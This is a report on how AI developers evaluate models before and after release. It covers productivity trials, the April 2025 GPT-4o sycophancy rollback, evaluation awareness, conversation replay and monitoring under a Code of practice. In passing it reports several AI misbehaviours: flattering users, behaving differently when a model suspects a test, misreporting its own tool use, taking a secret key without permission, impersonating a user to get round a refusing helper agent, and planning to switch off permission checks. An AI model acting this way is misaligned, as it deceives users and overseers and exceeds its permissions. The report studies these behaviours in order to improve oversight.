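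Four weeks may be too short for some effects, and longer studies usually give up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being, through less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but users chose how much to talk to the characters, and no correction can make that choice random.

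### Programmers who felt faster

Asking people whether a model helped them is risky because they can misjudge its effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

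METR (2025) considered the misjudgement a sturdier finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold for developers in general. Its follow-up supports that caution. From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates, in which a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
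|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, and METR calls its own data an unreliable signal. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Others (30% to 50% of those surveyed) withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. The remaining tasks were still assigned at random, but the tasks on which AI helps most were probably missing, so METR believes the true saving is larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

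As a technology becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to go without it for an experiment. To address this, METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay for participants, and fixed tasks.

People still report much larger gains than have been measured in trials. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

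The same caution applies to safety tests. Anthropic paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models, and had the pairs plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease with help from Mythos 5.1. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. Every pair had the model, so Anthropic could compare specialists with generalists but could not check that judgement.

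A trial that times individual tasks also leaves out any extra work that falls on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites usage data on 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. Without a randomised comparison, the data can't show that AI caused all of this, but they suggest that researchers should sometimes assign whole teams, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI.

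### Simulated targets

Testing some effects on people would itself do harm. Running a real campaign to discourage voting would be unethical even as an experiment, so Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on simulated social media, with other Claude models standing in for the public. Mythos 5.1 had to create accounts, post messages and keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks while the platforms banned some of its accounts and limited its activity.

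Anthropic's framework sets two levels of concern. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the targets noticing.

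The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 for discouraging voters and a median of 28.5 for inflaming social divisions. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had scored 24 and 23.5 respectively. The new scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with the second level, but the company classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. The second level also depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs, which a test with simulated people cannot establish.

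The second reason would apply even if the test were much harder. A language model playing a voter may change its position because the prompt implies that it should, or because another Claude model's arguments sway it unusually well. It may also be harder to persuade than a tired person scrolling on a phone. The test could therefore overstate or understate how persuasive the model is to people. An inconclusive result is not evidence that the model is safe, and Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it builds a more realistic test.

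Simulated people would be more useful if researchers first checked them against real ones. In a similar test, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 human conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, used it to choose among a chatbot's possible replies, and measured the effect on new participants. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, but only about 0.6 points on average to models from the large developers, so the predictor had learned something real about people. A developer could validate a simulated voter in the same way on a harmless topic, though success there would not guarantee success with an election.

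### What a developer can learn before full release

Effects on society are the outermost of the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues describe. A laboratory can't reproduce a whole society, but developers can still gather some evidence of these effects before releasing a model to everyone.

One source of evidence is staged access, in which a developer first gives the model to a limited group. This can be informative if the group resembles later users. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos 5.1 users is sensible for security, but it removes most of the people whose behaviour would be worrying, so a low rate of misuse among vetted users is weak evidence of a low rate among everyone else.

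Staged access becomes an experiment if the developer chooses at random who gets access first. Suppose the developer of the voice model enables outgoing calls in 20 of 40 regions, chosen at random, and banks report fraud losses in all 40. Randomizing by region makes sense because the victims are not the model's users, so randomizing by account would not separate people who are exposed from people who aren't. But the sample size is then closer to 40 than to the millions of people who live in those regions, and a gang in one region can call people in another. The experiment also raises an ethical problem because the people in the first 20 regions have not agreed to take part.

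In field tests, people use a product much as they would in ordinary life. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme in 2024. It combines tests of the model, red-teaming and field testing, so evaluators can see whether a fault that experts provoke on purpose also occurs in ordinary use. For the voice model, volunteers might agree to receive a few test calls at unannounced times over three months. By the tenth week, many would probably have stopped expecting a call, so their reactions would be more realistic than those of people in a laboratory.

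A developer can also combine such measurements in a simple model of the whole chain. With invented numbers, suppose gangs make 1,000,000 calls a month, 20% of people answer, 5% of those believe the caller, 20% of believers try to send money, and banks fail to stop half of the transfers:

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1,000 victims

To isolate the voice model's effect, the developer would have to subtract the victims the same gangs would have found without it. The larger problem is that errors multiply. If each of the five numbers could be half or double the assumed value, the answer could be anywhere from 31 to 32,000. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be closer to a factor of five (2^√5 ≈ 4.7).

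An estimate this rough can't settle whether to release the model, but it shows which measurements are worth making. A trial with volunteers could give a better estimate of the share of people who believe the caller, and banks could supply the share of transfers they stop. The number of calls is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what criminals decide to do.

### What appears only with mass use

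Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a voice companion raises the share of users who suffer a serious crisis from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Researchers would need about 240,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the formula used above for the laboratory trial. Yet if 100 million people used the product, it would cause 10,000 additional crises.

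Other effects appear only when many people use a model. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of knowledge and creative work becoming more uniform because everyone relies on the same few systems. A trial with 500 writers might find that each writer's stories improve, and no reader would notice a problem in any single story. But the stories would be less varied as a group, and the loss of variety would grow as more writers used the same model.

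People and institutions adapt. Once cloned voices are common, families may agree on a password, banks may delay large transfers, and gangs may move on to video. The share of people who believe a cloned voice in a trial this year could therefore be out of date next year, even if the model hasn't changed. And when nearly everyone uses a technology or lives among people who do, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They then have to rely on differences in when countries or industries adopted it, and on the monitoring that developers do after release.

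### Can developers be expected to forecast social effects?

A developer might object that this asks too much, because the developer can answer for what its model does but not for what criminals, banks, voters and parliaments do next. Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their scheme for similar reasons. Companies also typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR's (2026) essay on the biology trial, which one of METR's researchers helped run. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial.

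Most of the biology experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) who tried to predict the trial's result misjudged it, which strengthens the objection. They were predicting what 153 people would achieve in one laboratory, so a developer's forecast for a whole economy deserves little confidence.

Supporters of evaluation beyond the model reply that a developer that releases the voice model after testing only the voice is still making an unwritten forecast that the effects on society will be acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues hold that harm depends on the users and the setting as well as the model. They accept that developers may not know the direct effects on society until after release, but suggest that forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give early indications. They also point out that developers still control many of the interactions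 between a system and its users.

The biology trial also gives this reply some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range after forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's predictions. If a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, the forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. These forecasts are still opinions, and seeing other people's predictions may have narrowed the range as much as the trial did. But they link a measurable trial result to a consequence that researchers can't measure, and others can dispute each step.

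The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The objection is a convincing reason not to demand precise predictions about society, but a much weaker reason not to demand trials on individuals, since several research groups have now run them. METR considers skilled staff a scarcer resource for such trials than money. It estimates that the biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but the trial took four people more than a year to set up.

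METR therefore proposes running large trials of several models about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. Companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials, which would relieve individual developers of much of the work. The plan depends on releases being reversible. If a trial in March shows that a voice model released in January makes fraud much easier, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can still tighten the safeguards. A developer that has published the model's parameters cannot recall the copies, so the trial has to come before that kind of release.

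## Do results before release predict behaviour after it?

A developer can test the voice model for a month, but the developer needs to know how the model will behave over the following year, with users and cover stories that no tester chose. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to be calibrated well enough for their results to predict the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Providers may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real setting, and how varied it is.

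The Code separately requires internal validity, which means a result is accurate within the test. If the voice model refuses 99% of fraudulent requests in a large and carefully scored test, the figure may be internally valid. It is externally valid only if the model also refuses about 99% of requests from real fraudsters. Documentation can give reasons to expect this, but only data from after release can confirm it.

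The "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a widespread lack of external validity. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses of conventional tests that help explain it. The tests cover too few of the ways people use a model. Testers choose unusually hard or hostile prompts, so failure rates differ from those in ordinary use. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

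### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it made beforehand:

- **Fixed test sets** covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI runs these before it lets any users try a model.
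- **Hands-on sessions** gave experts time to talk with the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users so that OpenAI could compare ratings and usage. These users seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the merits. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't turned that research into a release test. A few experts had misgivings about the update, but OpenAI went with the good test results and released it.

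Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea uncritically and even supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

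By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

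The A/B test was the most realistic of the four checks because it involved real users with their own questions. But it measured approval, which flattery tends to increase. A realistic test can therefore still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. A similar pilot of the voice model would have the same problem, because a fraudster whose calls succeeded would give the model a thumbs-up.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned to add an opt-in trial phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and describe known limitations even for small updates.

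The company acknowledges that even with these changes, its evaluations won't catch everything. It noticed this problem within three days because the behaviour was common and obvious. A fault that affected one conversation in 10,000 could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To measure it, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

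A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, which look for misconduct, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The rate depended on the group of tests, and in real conversations it was 0.018%.

This suspicion appears more often in the outputs of some later models. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5 samples at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Anthropic found a significantly higher rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models, but in Anthropic's behavioural audit Claude Mythos 5.1 was in line with its predecessors.

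Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Evaluators estimate how much in several ways:

- **Splitting the results.** They compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This misses suspicions that the model never writes down.
- **Reading the reasoning.** A second model judges whether thoughts about grading or monitoring led to the good behaviour. OpenAI does this for Astra but cautions that the judgement depends on interpreting the text and does not establish cause.
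- **Translating internal activity into words.** Anthropic applied this to an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a dependent user well over many months. The translations described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading.
- **Changing the internal activity.** Anthropic's alignment tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found no misaligned behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This is better evidence of cause than the other methods provide, although suppressing the signal could also have disturbed something else.

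Evaluation awareness weakens evidence of good behaviour in particular. A clean record is what one would expect from a model that behaves well everywhere, but also from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Awareness also loosens the 3/n limit that n trials without a failure place on the failure rate p. If the model recognises a share q of the trials as tests, only the rest are informative about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the limit becomes:

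p < 3 / (n × (1 − q))

In the earlier example, 3,000 refusals in a row put the voice model's failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognises half of the requests as tests, that upper limit doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 trials are informative and the limit rises to 10%. The share it recognises, q, is uncertain because the share of runs in which a model voices suspicion probably underestimates it, and the model's success at spotting tests when asked probably overestimates it.

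Apollo Research drew a similar conclusion about Astra. It does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the rate of awareness was high and testing lasted only three days.

Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret if a model believes its surroundings are simulated, as in the incidents during testing. But the UK's AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they attacked outside targets.

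### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more representative by building them from real use. They also compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release. Their method has four steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, keeping everything up to each message and discarding what followed.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
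3. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds.
4. After release, the same grading model counts the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, though the forecasts benefited from a change the team made to the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

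When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual sets of deliberately difficult prompts cover only some of these behaviours. On those, replaying was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. The 92% and 54% would fit 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the sample may be small.

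Predicting exact rates was harder. Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the one for "calculator hacking" was too low by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. But a developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change, so it still has to run the replay.

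To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 writing the replies. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Had it been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic uses real sessions only sparingly in its audits, partly because conversations with one model differ from those a newer model would have. At least for these chat models, that seems to be a smaller problem than reproducing the environment.

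The replayed conversations also aroused less suspicion that they were tests. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method has other limits:

- The same grading model counts misbehaviour before and after release, so a kind that it fails to recognise would be missing from both figures.
- A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.
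- Old conversations may not show what happens when a model gets a new tool or attracts new kinds of users. For the voice model, conversations from a web page would contain no telephone calls.

Replaying might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, but only if someone had counted flattery or the audit had found it. OpenAI points out that the technique could estimate any property of a deployed model's behaviour, although the study tracked only 20. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

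Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of this method by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

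### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. OpenAI tried to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for Astra. Another language model simulated the agent's tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. To check how realistic this was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated work and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

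The halving of serious oversteps mentioned earlier is based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking for permission, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read workplace messages. Less serious flags also fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

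Evaluation awareness could explain some of the improvement, since it appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. However, when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

OpenAI identified the oversteps by examining the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Part of the recorded fall in oversteps may therefore be due to misconduct becoming harder to see. OpenAI also regards the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because the public uses the model for different work.

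A bank that used the voice model to serve customers would face similar limits. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have revealed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But in the simulations, tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses, so the tests don't cover delays, lasting changes to accounts or other side effects. Nubank therefore also evaluates the agents on live customers.

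### Monitoring use inside the company

Developers can also watch a model do real work before release, because their own staff use it first. Anthropic runs automated checks on its internal traffic, which includes ordinary work and tests. These checks produced the earlier finding that Claude Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses.

In one such case, a helper agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new helper, told it "I am [user's name]", and claimed that the user had written the review. An automatic safeguard blocked the command. In fewer than 0.001% of responses, the model planned to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off.

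These rates sound negligible, but a widely used model produces a great many responses. At exactly 0.01%, a billion interactions of one response each would contain:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 cases

Anthropic reports the rate as "less than" this figure, so the figure is an upper limit on the cases the checks detected, and the checks may have missed others. An agent may produce a hundred responses in one session. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of containing a workaround, about 1% of sessions would include one.

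Most of the 100,000 cases might do no harm, because Anthropic found that the model used the workarounds to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Staff traffic can also show how the voice model behaves for an engineer with a deadline, but it is an imperfect sample of public use because few employees will ask the model to defraud a pensioner.

### Monitoring after release under Measure 3.5

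Measure 3.5 of the Code requires providers to keep gathering information about capabilities, propensities, affordances and/or effects once a model is on the market. A provider that runs its own products with the model must monitor it there too. Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods, which providers must take into account but need not all use. The Code does not match the methods to the four targets, but the most direct uses are probably these:

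| Method | Targets it can inform | Use for the voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from end users | Propensity, effect | Complaints that it imitates people unasked |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Propensity, affordance, effect | Tips from call-centre staff |
| Incident reporting forms | Effect, affordance | Losses, and how the caller reached the victim |
| Bug bounties (rewards for finding faults) | Capability, propensity, affordance | Ways around refusals or call limits |
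| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Capability, propensity | Independent scores for voice imitation |
| Regular talks with affected groups | Effect | Meetings with banks and pensioners |
| Watching software repositories, malware, forums and social media | Affordance, capability, effect | Programs that connect it to telephone lines |
| Support for scientific study | All four | A trial with volunteers |
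| Privacy-preserving logs and analysis of inputs and outputs | Propensity, affordance | Refusal rates and numbers of calls |
| Records of broken usage rules and resulting incidents | Propensity, affordance, effect | Banned accounts linked to fraud reports |
| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | Propensity, capability | Signs that it knows a call is a scam |

User complaints and logs are the most convenient evidence for a provider to collect, but they reveal the least about the effects of fraud. The gang using the model has no reason to complain, and the people who lose money may never learn which model called them. The provider can see from its logs that one account made 5,000 calls, but not how many led to a transfer of money. To estimate losses, it would have to match its records with those of banks and police.

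Measure 3.5 also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including any hidden reasoning. Models are exempt if they are similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already met the Code's standards or predates the Code. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

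## What do developers' published evaluations cover?

Outsiders learn about most tests from the documents that developers publish with a model, which are organized differently from one developer to another. Anthropic groups its results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 into seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and model welfare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries. None of these schemes matches the Code's four targets, so readers have to re-sort the results by target to find out whether a developer has measured, say, the effects of speech.

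### Which version of which document

System cards can change after release, so comparisons should give the date of each version used. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, and Google revises its model cards from time to time. Model names can change too. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card (2025), Google renamed the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and called the newer version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". A result reported for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" could therefore belong to either model.

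The tested model may also differ slightly from the released one. xAI evaluated a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast, while Anthropic uses final versions unless it says otherwise.

The comparison below draws on these documents:

- **Anthropic:** the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026.
- **OpenAI:** the system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, 2026, and the 2026 cards for its voice model, GPT-Live, and its image product, ChatGPT Images 2.5.
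- **Google:** Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published newer cards in November. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 keeps the same order of main topics, judging by the section numbers in a review by the blogger Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It adds sections on impossible tasks and sandbox escapes, which were both weak points in the September tests. OpenAI moved its assessment of severe risks from section 10 in the GPT-6 Astra card to section 2 in the GPT-6.2 card, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

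### Five modalities and four targets

The marks in the table are based mainly on the documents' headings. "Tested" means the developer reports at least one evaluation aimed at that target in that modality. "Partly tested" means the evaluation covers only a narrow part of the target or uses a stand-in, such as simulated people. "Not reported" means the target has no heading or result of its own in that modality, although a relevant result could appear under a broader heading. "Not applicable" means the developer's models in this comparison do not offer the modality.

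| Modality | Capability | Propensity | Affordance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tested: Anthropic. Partly tested: OpenAI, Google | Partly tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Images | Partly tested: Anthropic, OpenAI | Tested: OpenAI. Not reported: Anthropic | Partly tested: OpenAI. Not reported: Anthropic | Not reported: Anthropic, OpenAI |
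| Audio | Partly tested: OpenAI. Not applicable: Anthropic | Tested: OpenAI. Not applicable: Anthropic | Partly tested: OpenAI. Not applicable: Anthropic | Not reported: OpenAI. Not applicable: Anthropic |
| Video | Not applicable: Anthropic, OpenAI | Not applicable: Anthropic, OpenAI | Not applicable: Anthropic, OpenAI | Not applicable: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Action | Tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tested: Anthropic, OpenAI. Partly tested: Google | Partly tested: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

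Google has no mark for images, audio or video because it publishes separate cards for the models that specialise in them.

**Text.** All three developers test their models for dangerous knowledge and misconduct. Google's report compares Argon with the company's thresholds for severe harm, called "critical capability levels", and includes an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach.

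Affordances get less attention. Anthropic earns a full mark because it ran the same kinds of conversation through its programming interface and its website, which have different system prompts. OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning in some tests, and Google measured how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaks, but each of these tests covers only one part of the setting. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Because of this affordance, a single refusal rate cannot describe both flagged and ordinary users.

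No developer gets a full mark for effects. Anthropic's biologists all had the model, so there was no comparison group. The 5.2 card has a larger exercise that also lacks one. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another judged that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. OpenAI's mental health test uses simulated users, so it cannot show whether the model makes real people's mental health better or worse.

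Google devotes about 11 pages of its report to assessing harmful manipulation, about five to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and two to cybersecurity. Page counts are weak evidence of quality. Of these risks, manipulation is the closest to an effect. Google DeepMind (2026) defines its manipulation threshold by whether someone could misuse a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation. Google still gets only a partial mark for effects because manipulation is one of many.

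**Images.** Claude models accept images but output only text, so image generation does not apply to them. Anthropic's image benchmarks, such as Chartography and BenchCAD, measure ordinary skills rather than dangerous ones. Its system card has no heading for harmful requests that contain pictures. The refusal tests for computer use involve screenshots, but the table lists those tests under action.

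OpenAI tested refusals for image input, by giving Astra requests that contained pictures, and for image output, by asking Images 2.5 for forbidden pictures. Capability is marked partial because graders checked only the final answer written in each of the image model's pictures. For affordances, OpenAI reported how often its filters blocked a request, but not what the model would have drawn without them. Neither card has a heading for whether viewers mistake the model's pictures for photographs, which would be an effect.

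**Audio.** This row matters most for telephone fraud. OpenAI tested how GPT-Live responds to spoken requests about crime, self-harm and other topics, so propensity gets a full mark. Capability does not get one, because OpenAI published no measure of how well the model can imitate a voice when someone tries hard to make it do so. Red-teamers worked without the outer safeguards, but OpenAI did not report the same attacks with the safeguards on. The GPT-Live card has no study of effects on listeners. OpenAI helped run the four-week trial of ChatGPT's earlier voices, but the results appeared in a research paper that a reader of the card could easily miss.

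Anthropic's models have no audio capabilities to test. Artificial Analysis' comparison page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists text and images as the newer model's inputs and text as its only output.

**Video.** None of the Anthropic or OpenAI models in the comparison produces video, and GPT-Live launched without live video.

**Action.** Anthropic and OpenAI both tested agents that write code or operate computers, and varied the agents' instructions or protections to see the effect. Google's report covers hacking, the automation of AI research and the monitoring of agents, but its headings do not show a comparison of the same agent in several settings.

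Some of the evidence on effects comes from Anthropic and Google, which both measured whether their models speed up the companies' own AI research. Google found no significant acceleration overall, although models were automating parts of the process. Anthropic judged the speed-up from Mythos 5.1 to be in line with current trends. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. OpenAI instead counted unintended outcomes, such as lost data, in simulated workplaces.

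Developers' published evaluations still rarely cover robots, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. That progress is evidence of what the model can do, but little evidence of whether it would refuse a dangerous instruction.

### Google's separate cards

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for the image model Nano Banana 2.1 (updated October 6, 2026) and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (updated November 5). One card, updated on September 24, covers four Gemini 3.8 Audio products, two of which turn text into speech.

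Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes an earlier member of the Omni family that takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. A model with these capabilities is suited to scams in which the victim sees and hears an imitation of a relative.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) says model cards are meant to give essential information, including "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". These categories fit propensity and safeguards better than effects on people.

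Separate cards make it easier to find the tests for one modality, but a gang can combine products, using a text model to plan the conversation and a video model to generate the face. Each card could be accurate even if nobody had tested the two models together.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

The table has no marks for Chinese developers because the evidence on them comes mainly from outsiders, who do not break it down by modality. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reviewed what seven companies had published about one model each. It listed "None" under biology and chemistry for DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). DeepSeek had therefore reported R1's general ability in text, such as its mathematics scores, but not dangerous capability in those two fields.

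That review is from July 2025, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a website that turns developers' model cards into trading cards so that readers can compare them. It includes DeepSeek V4-Pro, from August 2026, and Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Their inclusion shows that both companies published something, but not that either tested for severe risks.

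Other organisations can fill part of the gap, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can test an open-weight model. Anthropic (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, along with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic itself, in simulations of agents at work. It tested for harmful compliance, in which the model carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which the model pursues aims of its own. Such tests provide evidence about propensity, although Anthropic competes with the other developers whose models it tested.

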